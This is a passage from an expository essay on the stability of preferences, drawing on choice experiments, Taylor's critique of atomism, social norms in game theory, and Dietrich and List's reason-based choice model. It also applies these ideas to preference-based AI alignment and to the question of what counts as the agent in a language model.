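In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show that these results had no bearing on economics. They listed possible explanations, such as that the students had no reason to think carefully about imaginary money, and designed experiments to rule them out. In their first experiment, people who had chosen the safe bet put a higher price on the long shot about 56% of the time when they were paid a flat fee, and about 70% of the time when real winnings depended on their answers.

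Many economists explain such results without giving up stable preferences. According to Dietrich and colleagues, they assume that a person has stable preferences over some set of options, but that something else, such as a rule of thumb, a shift in perception or a lack of self-control, also affects the choice. Lichtenstein and Slovic's own explanation can take this form. Someone who has to name a price may start from the $16 she could win and not come down far enough. But this explanation leaves open which answer expresses her real preference. If the price is mistaken, she prefers the safe bet, but a different rule of thumb could just as well have distorted her choice between the bets. And to predict what she will do next, an economist needs to know whether she will have to choose or name a price.

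Kanwal and Tran go further and conclude from this research that people often construct their preferences while answering. They also describe evidence that choosing an option tends to make people value it more and the rejected one less, especially if they had no firm preference beforehand. This is a problem for anyone who pools choices. If the traveller takes the rocky bridge on Monday, she may become fonder of it, so the ranking the economist observes on Tuesday may partly result from Monday's choice.

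### Are individuals fickle-minded?

Game theorists have long known that people in laboratories don't maximize their own winnings. Behavioural game theorists try to correct the theory's predictions by adding terms to people's payoffs, such as a concern for fairness or a dislike of risk. Mathew McCubbins and Mark Turner (2014), in *Are Individuals Fickle-Minded?*, argue that this can work only if a person who shows such a concern in one game also shows it in very similar games. They agree with Stigler and Becker that the theory needs people to be consistent, but doubt that people are consistent enough.

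Their experiments gave consistency every chance. The same people played several closely related games under the same conditions within a few hours, with no training and almost no feedback, and with a new anonymous partner for each task. McCubbins and Turner analysed 190 of these people. The main games were:

- **Trust.** Both players start with $5. The first may send some of it to the second, and the experimenters triple whatever she sends. The second may then return any amount.
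- **Dictator.** One player divides her money with another, who has no say. McCubbins and Turner gave each dictator and her partner exactly the amounts that she and her partner had held halfway through Trust, so that she faced the second half of that game again with someone new.
- **Donation.** Both players start with $5. One may give some of it away, and the experimenters multiply the gift by four.
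- **Majority Public Goods.** Ten players each keep $5 or put it in a pot. If at least six contribute, the experimenters triple the pot and divide it equally among all ten. Otherwise the contributors lose their money.

A player who cares only about her own winnings returns nothing in Trust and gives nothing in Dictator or Donation. Of the 105 people who received money in Trust, 64 returned some and 41 returned none. McCubbins and Turner then followed these people through the other games:

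| Behaviour so far | Next game | Gave | Did not give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 returned money in Trust | Dictator | 41 | 23 |
| 41 returned nothing in Trust | Dictator | 4 | 37 |
| 41 gave in both games | Donation | 30 | 11 |
| 23 gave in Trust but not in Dictator | Donation | 12 | 11 |
| 37 gave in neither game | Donation | 11 | 26 |
| 30 gave in all three games | Majority Public Goods | 17 | 13 |
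| 26 gave in none of the three | Majority Public Goods | 5 | 21 |

Over the four games, 17 of the 105 people were generous every time, 21 were ungenerous every time, and the other 67 did some of each. Anyone who sorted them into generous and selfish types after the first game would have been wrong about most of them by the fourth.

McCubbins and Turner conclude that the assumption of consistent individuals is not yet warranted, though they say their data don't prove it false. The same figures also show that people's choices are far from random. Those who returned money in Trust were more than six times as likely to give in Dictator as those who returned nothing (64% against 10%). If people's choices in Trust, Dictator and Donation had been unrelated, only about a quarter of the 105 would have been generous in all three or ungenerous in all three. More than half (56) were.

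Someone with stable preferences could also behave differently from game to game. In Trust, but not in Dictator, the other player has just done her a favour, so a person who always repays favours and never gives to strangers would return money in Trust and keep it in Dictator, as 23 people did. Donation differs from both because a gift costs the giver only a quarter of what the other player receives, and because the two players start with equal amounts. In Dictator, each of the 105 had at least twice as much as her partner, so a person who dislikes inequality would give in Dictator and not in Donation. McCubbins and Turner acknowledge that even a selfish player should contribute in Majority Public Goods if she expects exactly five others to do so, so her choice there depends partly on what she expects the others to do.

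McCubbins and Turner would call these explanations epicycles, after the extra circles that ancient astronomers supposedly added to their model of the heavens whenever it failed to fit. They accept such additions as new hypotheses that still need testing on new data, but not as explanations of the data that prompted them. That requirement is fair, and the hypothesis that people have a taste for returning favours could meet it, because it predicts that more people in the next group will give in Trust than in Dictator.

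A stable preference would explain less in their comparison of Trust with the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Of the 105 people who sent money as first player in Trust, 32% cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 24% of the 85 who sent nothing. With groups this small, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The comparison is also rough, because McCubbins and Turner combined four wordings of the dilemma and because a selfish person may also send money in Trust if she expects a good return.

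The expectation matters because game theory requires players to be right about each other. *Can We Build Behavioral Game Theory?*, by Lucas, McCubbins and Turner, describes a battery of 17 games with 200 people. This battery appears to overlap heavily with the one in the chapter, so the results are not an independent replication. Participants earned $3 for each correct guess about what their partners had done or expected. Only 15% consistently made guesses that fit the standard solution of Trust, in which everyone expects everyone else to send nothing.

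Lucas and colleagues also tried to predict how much each person returned in Trust from the amount she had received and her choices in the related games. They take it as a bad sign for behavioural game theory that more than 40% of the variation remained unexplained, but a model that explains over half the variation in what people do has some predictive value. Some of its success comes from including the amount a person received, which depended on her partner. For example, only one of the 80 people who received nothing returned any money.

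### Predictable crowds

An economist may not need to predict what individuals do. Gary Becker showed in 1962 that the law of demand can hold in a market even if the people in it have no stable preferences. Suppose each shopper has $12 and spends a random share of it on apples, with every share from none to all equally likely. Shoppers spend $6 on apples on average, which buys six at $1 each or three at $2 each. Average demand falls when the price rises because the same money buys fewer apples.

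Random changes of mind can cancel out in the same way. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, report that for at least 75 years about a quarter of survey respondents have given different answers when asked the same question twice. Yet if 600 people out of 1,000 say yes the first time, and 125 then switch in each direction, 600 will still say yes the second time. A player in a game can also choose a move using only averages. In Lucas and colleagues' version of Trust, first players sent $1.43 on average and second players returned an average of $1.23. Someone who wanted only money and knew only these two averages about her partner would do better to send nothing.

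This reply works when people change their minds independently of each other, but not when something pushes them all the same way. Support for the sure programme differed by about 50 percentage points between Tversky and Kahneman's two wordings, so a pollster who used one wording would have badly misjudged a vote that used the other. An aggregate prediction therefore still requires either a constant context or a separate measurement for each context.

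Averages are also of limited use for dealing with a particular person. An AI assistant that learns a user's wishes from her past choices can average those choices to remove her random slips, but this also mixes what she wanted last year with what she wants now. The learner in the traveller example did the same when it concluded from ten crossings that the traveller had no preference between the rocks and the walk.

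## The view that agents and their preferences are not separate units

An assistant that learns what a user wants from her past choices has no information about how she came to want it. Most economic models also start with the individual and her choices. Critics of atomism object that people get many of their preferences, and even their ability to choose, from others, so a model that starts with the individual alone leaves out part of what it is meant to describe.

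The best-known of these critics is the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor. His essay *Atomism* (1985; first published in 1979) applies the word to the social contract theories of the seventeenth century and their successors, which picture society as a collection of individuals pursuing mainly individual ends. He concedes that hardly anyone but atomism's opponents uses the word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Communitarianism*, his target was the libertarian Robert Nozick. In theories like Nozick's, people have rights whether or not they owe anything to their society.

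### How people become able to choose

Taylor's argument against such theories has five steps.

1. People have rights because they have certain capacities. A woman has a right to choose her religion, and a tree does not, because she can form convictions and decide how to live.
2. Anyone who thinks that a capacity gives people rights must think that it is valuable, and so must think it good that people develop it.
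3. People can develop this capacity only in a society, and they can develop it fully only in a society of a certain kind. They need a language in which to describe the alternatives, families that bring them up to choose, and institutions that keep the alternatives open.
4. Anyone who claims the right therefore has an obligation to help sustain a society of that kind.
5. A theory that treats rights as basic, and obligations to society as optional extras, is therefore inconsistent.

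The conclusion is about rights, which do not appear in decision theory or game theory. The third step is more relevant here, because if people acquire from others the capacity to choose, no chooser can exist before society does.

That step makes two claims, one about causes and one about what people choose between. The causal claim is that a child who grew up without language or company would never learn to compare careers. This is very plausible, but a modeller can still describe an adult's preferences without describing the people who helped form them. The other claim is that many options exist only within a society. Nobody can prefer being a judge to being a barrister where there are no courts. The adult's preferences therefore depend on society for as long as she has them, since she could no longer act on this one if the courts closed. Even so, the claim doesn't contradict any axiom.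 In Savage's theory, a modeller can list "being a judge" as an outcome without explaining what courts are.

Taylor's later work raises a harder problem for a single ranking. He holds that some goods have a claim on us whatever we prefer, and that we find these goods in the social world rather than invent them. Suppose a novelist has to choose between finishing a chapter and sitting with her dying father. She probably thinks it would be wrong to stay at her desk, and doesn't just compare the strength of two desires, as she might with two desserts. A utility function that gives a higher number to sitting with her father predicts her choice but omits this thought. The modeller could add the wrongness to the outcome, just as Broome added cowardice to Maurice's evening at home. But then somebody has to explain why staying at her desk would be wrong, and the explanation will refer to what people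 around her think daughters owe their fathers.

### Whether anybody is an atomist

Many liberals replied that they had never denied any of this. John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the main target of Taylor's allies, discusses at length how people come to care about justice. That discussion is in the third part of a long book, however, and few readers got that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Will Kymlicka accepts that a culture determines which ways of life people see as worth living, but adds that people still have plenty of room to choose among them and need to be able to reconsider whatever they were brought up to value.

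A second reply is that someone may value society only as a means. She may support the courts the way she pays for house insurance, because she might need them one day. If so, she can accept that she depends on society and still have entirely private ends. In later essays, Taylor answers that some goods are shared in a stronger sense. A dam protects each household in a valley separately, and each would still want it if the others moved away. In a friendship, part of what each friend values is that they both value it and both know this. If one stops caring, the other loses the good itself. This describes friendship fairly well, but it doesn't show that people need to feel this way about their courts.

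Taylor's allies also argue that some attachments are so much a part of a person that she cannot give them up without serious psychological damage. The encyclopedia's examples include a child's attachment to its mother and an Inuit person's identity as an Inuit. If they are right, society may make preferences more stable than an atomist would expect. One can therefore reject atomism and still accept stable preferences, although critics often reject both.

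### What players have to share

The economist Herbert Gintis argued from within game theory that separate players with separate payoffs are not enough. His argument lends Taylor some support, even though game theory describes each player by a separate payoff function.

Suppose two friends want to spend the evening together but can't contact each other. She would rather go to a concert, and he would rather see a film. If they both go to the same event, the one who prefers it gets 2 points and the other gets 1. If they go to different events, both get 0. Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. This game has three: both friends go to the concert, both go to the film, or each picks their own favourite two-thirds of the time. In the third, they meet on only four evenings in nine and average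 two-thirds of a point each.

Now suppose they follow a custom of going to concerts in odd weeks and films in even weeks. They always meet, each gets an average payoff of 1.5, and neither can gain by breaking the custom alone. This is a correlated equilibrium, in which the players coordinate through a signal that both respond to. The payoffs don't determine which signal they will use, and each has to believe that the other follows the custom. If she thinks they alternate by weeks and he thinks whoever had the harder day gets to choose, they will often miss each other, although both are rational and want to meet.

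Gintis (2010), in *Social norms as choreography*, compares a social norm to a choreographer who tells each player which step to take. He proposes that a norm creates a larger game in which everyone's best move is to follow the signal. In his view, the earlier theory that norms help people choose among a game's Nash equilibria covers some important situations but not most. He also considers the knowledge required for a Nash equilibrium very demanding and usually implausible. A correlated equilibrium requires players to have a common prior, meaning that they assign the same probabilities to events before any of them learns anything privately. Rationality does not guarantee this, so Gintis attributes it to the players' shared culture. *Homo Socialis* (2015) also proposes correlated equilibrium as the basis for modelling norms, and presents it as an extension of Thomas Schelling's idea that people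 coordinate on whichever solution stands out.

Gintis's argument supports Taylor only in part. It shows that players need beliefs that no player could work out alone, but not that preferences themselves come from society. The friends' payoffs of 2, 1 and 0 still belong to each of them separately, and they learn from the culture only what to expect from each other.

Norms that people follow at a loss may provide one. Gintis points out that when the choreographer has perfect information, his theory needs to assume only a common prior and that people obey a norm when they lose nothing by doing so. But people also tip waiters in towns they will never visit again. A modeller can give the tipper a preference for obeying norms, but that mostly restates the fact that she tipped. In *Norms as Equilibria*, Lahno (2016) surveys Gintis's theory and its main rival, by Cristina Bicchieri, and concludes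 that a pure theory of rational choice cannot fully explain why people feel bound by a norm. Such a theory can show that people benefit from following a custom once everyone follows it, but it doesn't explain why someone who breaks the custom feels guilty and not just unlucky.

### Values behind the preferences

Atomism matters in AI because developers train systems on what people choose. Typically, someone reads two answers from a chatbot and marks the better one, and the developers use many such marks to fit a reward function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the thinking behind this method "preferentist". They describe it as a cluster of four views: that people approximately maximize a utility function, that rational agents ought to maximize expected utility, that an AI system serves one person by satisfying her preferences, and that it serves many people by satisfying some aggregate of theirs.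 They say most approaches to alignment assume at least two of these views.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute the first idea, arguing that people construct preferences from reasons and values. A person who marks one answer as better may be judging its honesty, tact or usefulness rather than expressing a wish of her own. If a developer asks her which of two refusals is more polite, her answer is a judgement about politeness, and he would be wrong to conclude that she wants more refusals of that kind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers make a similar mistake when they pool judgements about particular norms as if each were a person's overall preference.

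Some who hold this view therefore propose aligning an AI system with the standards of its social role. A general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, and the people it affects should negotiate those standards. We judge human professionals in a similar way. We expect a pharmacist to refuse some customers, and we don't call her a bad pharmacist for failing to satisfy their preferences. The proposal is less helpful where a role is new or people disagree about it, because the negotiation then has to settle the same conflicts that aggregating preferences was supposed to.

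*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extends the criticism to institutions. Someone opens an app because she wants to feel close to her friends. The app records how long she scrolls, the company reports her as a daily active user, and investors see quarterly revenue. Each measure may be accurate, but even the first omits her reason for opening the app. A preference ordering can't recover that reason, because different reasons can produce the same choices. For example, a man may put his career before his family because he is ambitious or because his relatives have pressured him.

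Economists have tried to fix this problem by ignoring choices people make under the influence of addiction, or by asking what people would want if they had full information. Edelman and colleagues reply that somebody must first decide which influences to discount and what counts as full information, and that preferences can't settle either question. This resembles Broome's difficulty with justifiers, where transitivity did not constrain preferences until somebody judged which differences were worth caring about.

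Another option is to write the values down in ordinary language, as AI companies do when they publish principles for their models. Edelman and colleagues find this too loose, because a text alone doesn't distinguish a value from a slogan, and vague principles need constant patching when new cases come up. What they want instead are "thick models of value". A thick concept, such as cruelty or generosity, describes and evaluates at the same time. A thick model would restrict what can count as a value, much as grammar restricts what can count as a sentence, while leaving people to decide which values to hold. It would have to meet three conditions:

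- It must distinguish values from passing tastes, addictions and the effects of manipulation.
- It must represent norms and goods that people hold in common.
- It must record why people hold a value, so that somebody can apply the value to a case that nobody foresaw.

For example, if a user asks for help with her health, an assistant with such a model might work out that she wants energy and enjoyment rather than the longest possible life. Edelman and colleagues admit that the approach is still mostly theoretical and has few implementations. It also wouldn't do away with rankings, because an assistant that understands why the user cares about her health must still recommend either the swimming or the early nights. An observer could fit a utility function to many such recommendations. But the ranking would come at the end of the reasoning, and would change when the reasons did.

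Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most do not define values and rely heavily on preferences as a substitute. They worry that this reduces complicated, culturally specific ideas to choices between two options. They also note that researchers increasingly replace human raters with synthetic data and language model judges, which could leave people fewer ways to dispute the values a system learns.

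Ahmed and colleagues chose influential papers to review and built on Zhi-Xuan's critique, so their review is evidence of how common the practice is among such papers, but not an independent test of the critique. A paper can use preferences as training data without claiming that values are only preferences. But if most papers don't define values, readers can't tell whether a system that predicts preferences better is any closer to human values.

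### Individualism as a method

Defenders of the standard models have two main replies. The first is that individualism can be a method of explaining what people do rather than a claim about what they are like. Methodological individualism, a term Joseph Schumpeter introduced into economics, means starting from individuals to describe economic relationships. Ross observes that most people look after themselves in many situations and also recognise duties to groups, so calling them either individualists or collectivists would be a false choice. Scholars therefore mostly discuss individualism as a method, and an economist can use it to study churches and trade unions without assuming that their members are isolated.

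The economist Kenneth Arrow thought that even the method needs social variables that don't attach to any particular person. The friends' custom of alternating is an example. Each friend has a belief about it, but listing their beliefs separately would miss that they match. Drakopoulos (2022), in *The Conceptual Resilience of the Atomistic Individual in Mainstream Economic Rationality*, adds that many models of whole economies now use a single "representative agent", whose choices stand for everyone's. This makes the mathematics manageable, but a model with only one person can't represent relations between people.

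### Utility functions that include other people

The second reply is that a utility function can include anything a person cares about, including other people. In 1974 Gary Becker added a term to the utility function for characteristics of others that matter to a person, such as their opinion of him. The person can raise this term by his own efforts, but part of it comes from his surroundings. Suppose a man earns $50,000 and would have to spend $5,000 on gifts and good works to earn the respect his neighbours already have for him. Becker would put his "social income" at $55,000. If the man moves to a town where nobody knows him, his social income falls by $5,000, although his salary stays the same.

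Drakopoulos describes a 1998 model by Andrew Clark and Andrew Oswald in which a number between 0 and 1 sets how much a person cares about how she compares with others. At 0 she doesn't compare herself with others, as in textbook models, and at 1 she cares only about her relative position. George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton (2000) made a person's utility depend on her identity, which depends on her social category and on how well she and others follow the prescriptions for it. In a 2005 paper they extended this approach to organizations and concluded that a worker who identifies with her firm needs less incentive pay.

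These models answer anyone who thinks that a utility function must be selfish. To test whether they also answer Taylor, consider a model in the style of Richard Layard, with simple numbers. Everyone is identical, earns one unit of income for each 40 hours of work a week, and compares their income with the average:

utility = own income − ½ × average income − ½ × (work)²

Each person does best by working one unit, or 40 hours, whatever the others do. If everyone does this, each person's utility is 1 − ½ − ½ = 0. If everyone worked 20 hours, each person's utility would be ½ − ¼ − ⅛ = ⅛, which is better for all of them, but anyone who went back to 40 hours would get ahead of the rest. The model includes an effect of other people's work that a purely private utility function would miss, and it leads to a definite policy. A 50% income tax, with the revenue shared equally, would bring everyone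 down to 20 hours.

Suppose that advertising produced the ½ in front of average income, and that a ban on advertising would reduce it to zero. Everyone would then work 40 hours again and have a utility of ½. That utility can't be meaningfully compared with the ⅛ that they get with the tax, because the two numbers come from different utility functions, each with an arbitrary zero and unit. The model can predict how long people would work under either policy, but it can't determine which policy is better for them, because the ban changes the preferences used to compare the policies.

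Drakopoulos treats "independent" preferences and preferences "taken as given" as the same thing, but Layard's model suggests keeping them apart. The people in it care what others earn, so their preferences are not independent, but the model still takes those preferences as given. Taylor's point concerns where the utility function comes from, which adding other people to the function does not address. A modeller can partly address it by letting this year's advertising, or the neighbours' behaviour, determine next year's weight on average income. The model can then predict how preferences form, but judging whether people were better off before or after the change requires a standard that doesn't come from either set of preferences. Taylor thinks this standard has to come from values that people share and can argue about, as do Edelman and colleagues.

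Robert Pollak found a related difficulty within standard economics in 1976. If a person's preferences depend on what others buy, her purchases show only what she wants given what everyone else has, not whether she would be happier if everyone had less. An app that learns from her scrolling has the same limitation, since she may scroll only because her friends do.

### Which entity is the agent

Atomism is a poor description of a language model. The network learns from text that millions of people wrote, developers then train it on other people's judgements, and the user's words help determine every reply. At least four things could therefore be the agent, whereas with people it is usually obvious who is choosing.

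| Candidate | What it consists of | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| The trained network | the weights, which stay the same for every user | when the developer retrains or retires it |
| One conversation | the network's replies to one user, from the first prompt to the last | when the user stops |
| The persona | the character that the network takes on, such as a patient tutor | when nothing plays that character any more |
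| The network with its tools | the network together with its stored notes, search engine and other software | when somebody dismantles the system |

In practice, networks, conversations, personas and systems do not always match one to one. A developer can run thousands of conversations on one network at once. The same persona can return in tomorrow's conversation, and it can continue on a new network after an upgrade. A trading system may keep its notes and bank account when its owner replaces the network.

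The choice between these candidates affects what counts as a change of preference. Suppose an insurance company uses a network to assess claims, and a charity uses the same network to help people make them. The network advises the insurer to reject a doubtful claim and the charity's client to press the same claim. If the network is the agent, its preferences depend on context. If each persona is an agent, there are two agents with different preferences, and both may be consistent. The role-based standards of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues fit the second description, since they would require an assessor and an advocate to behave differently even when both run on the same weights.

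A researcher could use this freedom to explain away any inconsistency by claiming that a new agent was present whenever the answers changed. Researchers can prevent this by defining the agent before looking at the choices, as Mamou's reply suggested for outcomes. The purpose of the study can guide the definition. A developer deciding whether to release a network needs to know what it does in all its roles, so for her the network is the natural unit, and the measured shifts in models' preferences between settings count as inconsistencies in one agent. A bank that wants to know whether a trading system will empty an account should study the network together with its tools, because the network alone can't move money.

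### Two copies of one model in a prisoner's dilemma

The number of agents also affects what game theory predicts. Suppose two copies of one language model play a prisoner's dilemma in separate conversations and can't communicate. Each scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 5 and the other scores 0.

If the copies are two players and each maximises only its own score, both defect, because defecting scores higher whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). If they are two parts of one player that maximises their total score, both cooperate, because the total is 6 when both cooperate, 5 when one does and 2 when neither does. The weights and prompts can be identical in both cases, so the opposite predictions come only from whether the modeller counts the copies as one player or two.

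Two separate players might also cooperate because they expect to think alike. Suppose each copy believes that the other will make the same choice with probability *p*. A copy that treats its own choice as evidence about the other's would expect a payoff of 3*p* from cooperating and *p* + 5(1 − *p*) from defecting, so it would cooperate if *p* were above 5/7, or about 71%. Evidential decision theorists accept this reasoning. Causal decision theorists reject it, because neither copy can affect the other and defecting has the higher payoff whatever the other has chosen. The argument is harder to apply to language models, which usually pick their words partly at random. If both copies cooperate with a known probability and the random draws are independent, one copy's draw is no evidence about the other's.

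Since both copies can cooperate for either reason, seeing them do so would not reveal whether they are one player or two. Raising the score for defecting alone from 5 to 7 would help, because the predictions then separate:

| How the modeller describes the copies | Lone defector scores 5 | Lone defector scores 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, each acting for itself | both defect | both defect |
| Two players, each certain that the other will match its choice and treating this as a reason | both cooperate | both cooperate |
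| One player that can direct each copy separately | both cooperate | one defects and the other cooperates |
| One player that must give both copies the same instruction | both cooperate | each cooperates with probability 5/6 |

In the third row, the single player gives up one copy's score to get a total of 7 instead of 6. To do this, it needs some way to tell the copies apart, such as a label in each prompt. Without one, the best it can do is have both copies randomize in the same way, which gives each an average of about 3.08.

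All of this assumes that the scores matter to the copies, but in real uses the scores often stand for what somebody else wants. If a buyer and a seller of a used car both ask copies of one model to negotiate for them, every dollar that one user gains the other loses. A single player that added the two results together would have no reason to haggle, since the total is the same at any price. The users need two players, even though the copies share the same weights. They could check whether they have two by replacing one copy with a different model that makes the same offers. If the remaining copy bargains harder against the different model than it did against the other copy, it was not negotiating only for its own user.

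## The view that context can be built into the model

A network that advises an insurer to reject a claim and also advises the claimant to press it could count as one agent or two. Anyone who counts it as one has to explain why it prefers different things in the two jobs. Dietrich and List (2016) offer such an explanation for people in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, and a modeller could apply it to machines. They propose that an agent sees each option as a bundle of properties, cares about only some of them, and picks the option whose bundle it ranks highest. Its choices can then change with the context while its ranking of bundles stays the same.

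The bundles also supply the reasons that a preference alone leaves out. For example, a teacher who turned down banking may have seen teaching as a way to promote learning and banking as a way to make money, and cared more about learning.

### Properties, and which of them matter

In this model the context can include even the agent's own state, such as being drunk. Properties belong to an option in a context, and there are three kinds:

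- **Option properties.** An option that has one of these in any context has it in every context. A low-fat yoghurt is low-fat wherever it is on sale.
- **Context properties.** If one option in a context has one of these, they all do. An example is that music is playing.
- **Relational properties.** These depend on both the option and the context. The same yoghurt can be the cheapest in one shop and not in another.

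The modeller starts by listing the properties that might matter. A function M then gives, for each context K, the set M(K) of properties that the agent cares about there. Finally, a single ranking orders bundles of properties, and it is the same in every context. If P(x, K) is the set of listed properties that option x has in context K, the agent sees x as

seen(x, K) = P(x, K) ∩ M(K)

which contains the properties that x has and the agent cares about. The agent chooses an option whose bundle ranks at least as high as the bundle of every other option on the menu.

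M must satisfy one rule, which is that the agent cares about the same things in any two contexts with the same context properties. A modeller who claims that a shopper cares about fat in one shop but not in another therefore has to point to a difference between the shops.

### Four guests and a basket of fruit

Dietrich and List illustrate the model with four dinner guests who each choose from a basket of fruit. Every fruit is big, medium or small, which are option properties. A basket has the context property of offering chocolate if any fruit in it has a chocolate coating. A fruit has the relational property of being polite to take if it isn't the last of its kind in the basket.

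- Bonnie always takes the biggest fruit.
- Pauline takes the biggest fruit that is polite to take, or simply the biggest if none is polite.
- Coco doesn't mind which fruit he gets unless the basket offers chocolate. The smell makes him hungry, and he takes the biggest.
- William chooses as Pauline does unless the basket offers chocolate. The smell makes him forget his manners, and he chooses as Bonnie does.

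Three baskets are enough to tell them apart:

| Basket | Bonnie | Pauline | Coco | William |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two small apples, one big banana | banana | apple | any fruit | apple |
| two small apples, two big bananas | banana | banana | any fruit | banana |
| two small apples, one big banana, one small chocolate-covered pear | banana | apple | banana | banana |

Pauline takes a small apple over a big banana from the first basket and does the opposite with the second, and no single ranking of fruits can produce both choices. Yet she cares about the same four properties at every dinner, namely big, medium, small and polite, and she always ranks bundles of them like this:

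big and polite ≻ medium and polite ≻ small and polite ≻ big ≻ medium ≻ small

In the first basket, the banana is the last of its kind, so she sees it only as big and ranks it below the apples, which are small and polite to take. Adding a second banana makes both bananas polite to take, so she ranks them at the top. Her choice changes because the bananas now have a property that the lone banana lacked.

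William ranks bundles exactly as Pauline does, and without chocolate he also cares about the same four properties. When he smells the pear in the third basket, he stops caring about politeness, and it drops out of M. The apples are still polite to take, but he now sees only one big fruit and three small ones, so he takes the banana.

An agent has context-variant motivation if it cares about different properties in different contexts. It has context-related motivation if the properties it cares about include relational or context properties. Each guest represents one combination, and in this table P(x) stands for the option properties of x alone:

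| | Always cares about the same properties | Cares about different properties in different contexts |
|---|---|---|
| **Cares only about option properties** | Bonnie: P(x) ∩ M | Coco: P(x) ∩ M(K) |
| **Also cares about relational or context properties** | Pauline: P(x, K) ∩ M | William: P(x, K) ∩ M(K) |

Dietrich and List suggest that context-variant motivation often underlies lapses such as framing effects, and that context-related motivation often underlies more sophisticated behaviour such as following norms.

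Neither Pauline nor William has context-invariant preferences over fruit. A modeller can equivalently say that their ranking of fruits changes with the basket or that they have a fixed ranking of fruits as they see them. In the model, preferences over bundles of properties are therefore context-invariant, but preferences over options are not. The model can also cover changes over time, because a context can include the date. A religious convert who used to judge feasts by the food and now judges them by their piety may have changed what she cares about without changing her ranking of bundles.

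A modeller could treat a lone banana and a banana with a spare as two different options, as Broome did with Maurice's evenings at home. Dietrich and List reply that the modeller doesn't know in advance how the agent will see an option, and that in a legitimate sense it is the same banana in both baskets. In their model, Maurice's evening at home would remain one option, which has the relational property of being cowardly whenever he could have gone climbing.

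The list of properties then plays the role that Broome gave to justifiers. A list with a separate property for every option in every context would bring back the emptiness problem, but a short list rules out a good deal. With the five properties in the fruit example, no model can explain why a guest insists on a big apple over a big banana when there are plenty of both, because the two fruits have the same listed properties. The modeller could add "apple" to the list, but would have to do so before testing the model on the guest's next choices.

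### Predicting choices among new options

According to Dietrich and List, a bare preference ranking supports only two kinds of prediction. If an old menu comes up again, the agent will make the same choice, though we could predict that without a ranking. If a new menu contains only options the agent has already ranked, the agent will choose the highest-ranked one. A host who knows only how his guests rank apples, bananas and pears therefore can't predict what they will choose when a mango is also offered.

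Properties allow more, because a mango can be big, and polite to take, like any other fruit. How much more depends on what the host is willing to assume about M at the new dinner. Dietrich and List define three kinds of prediction:

| Prediction | What the new basket must have in common with old ones | What the host has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Its fruits have the same bundles of listed properties as those in some old basket. | Some model of this kind fits all the guest's choices, old and new. |
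| Semi-courageous | It has the same context properties as some old basket, and the guest sees the same bundles in it as in some old basket. | The particular model that fits the old choices also fits the new ones. |
| Courageous | The guest sees the same bundles in it as in some old basket, but the only context properties that have to match are those known to affect what the guest cares about. | In addition, no other context property affects what the guest cares about. |

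Suppose the new basket holds one big mango and two small plums. Its bundles match those of the big banana and the two small apples, so the host can cautiously predict that Pauline will take a plum. If it holds two big mangoes and one small plum instead, the bundles are new because the big fruits are now the polite ones. But Bonnie doesn't care about politeness and has seen big and small fruits before, so the host can make the semi-courageous prediction that she will take a mango.

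A courageous prediction can go badly wrong. Suppose the host has watched William at many dinners, none with chocolate. William made the same choices as Pauline every time, and once took an apple from a basket of two small apples, one big banana and one small plum. Tonight a small chocolate-covered pear replaces the plum. The semi-courageous method makes no prediction, because the host has never seen William near chocolate. The courageous method predicts an apple, because nothing the host has seen has changed what William cares about, but he takes the banana.

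Dietrich and List prove that each kind of prediction is correct if its assumption is true, but nobody can establish from the old choices that the assumption is true. A large and varied sample of contexts helps. If a shopper has never been in a shop that sells luxury goods, nobody can tell from her past purchases whether luxury goods would change what she cares about.

### Several models for the same choices

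Dietrich and List also prove that every context-variant model has a counterpart in which the agent always cares about the same properties and makes the same choices as in the original. Coco, for example, might care at every dinner about the size of the fruit and whether the basket offers chocolate. He would rank all fruits equally in baskets without chocolate, and by size in baskets with it. William might always care about all five properties, and rank fruits by size alone when there is chocolate and as Pauline does when there isn't. We can't tell from his past choices whether he stops caring about politeness when there is chocolate or has a constant preference for being polite when there is none.

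The two models of William can still differ in what they predict about new choices. Suppose that at a dinner without chocolate he once took a big banana over a medium apple, when each was the last of its kind. At dinners with chocolate, he has only chosen between big and small fruits. Tonight the basket contains a big banana and a medium chocolate-covered pear. If chocolate makes him care only about size, he sees a big fruit and a medium one, as he did before, and will take the big one. If he always cares about chocolate, he sees a big fruit and a medium fruit, each in a chocolate basket. He has never compared those two bundles, so this model makes no prediction.

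The same ambiguity affects the diner who switched from chicken to fish when he heard about the lamb. Suppose the chicken is cheap and plain, the lamb is expensive and excellent, and the fish is in between. Dietrich and List suggest that one reason a middle option appeals to people may be that they count the respects in which each option beats at least one other on the menu. Without the lamb, the chicken beats the fish on price and the fish beats the chicken on quality, so the diner may take either. With the lamb, the fish beats the lamb on price and the chicken on quality, while the chicken beats the others only on price and the lamb only on quality. The diner may care about this count at every meal, as Pauline cares about politeness. Or the lamb may have made him care that fish is cheaper than lamb, which was already true, in which case he is more like Coco.

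Dietrich and List suggest several ways to choose between models that fit equally well. A modeller can leave out any property that makes no observable difference to the agent's choices. She can also use evidence other than choices, such as brain measurements or what people say about themselves. They think people may know which properties they care about better than they know what made them care, so Coco might report that he wanted a big fruit without realizing that the smell had made him care about size. Finally, the modeller can look for simplicity, but each of Coco's models is simpler in one way. His original model needs at most three properties at a time but has to change them, while his constant model uses the same four at every dinner.

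### What makes a property count

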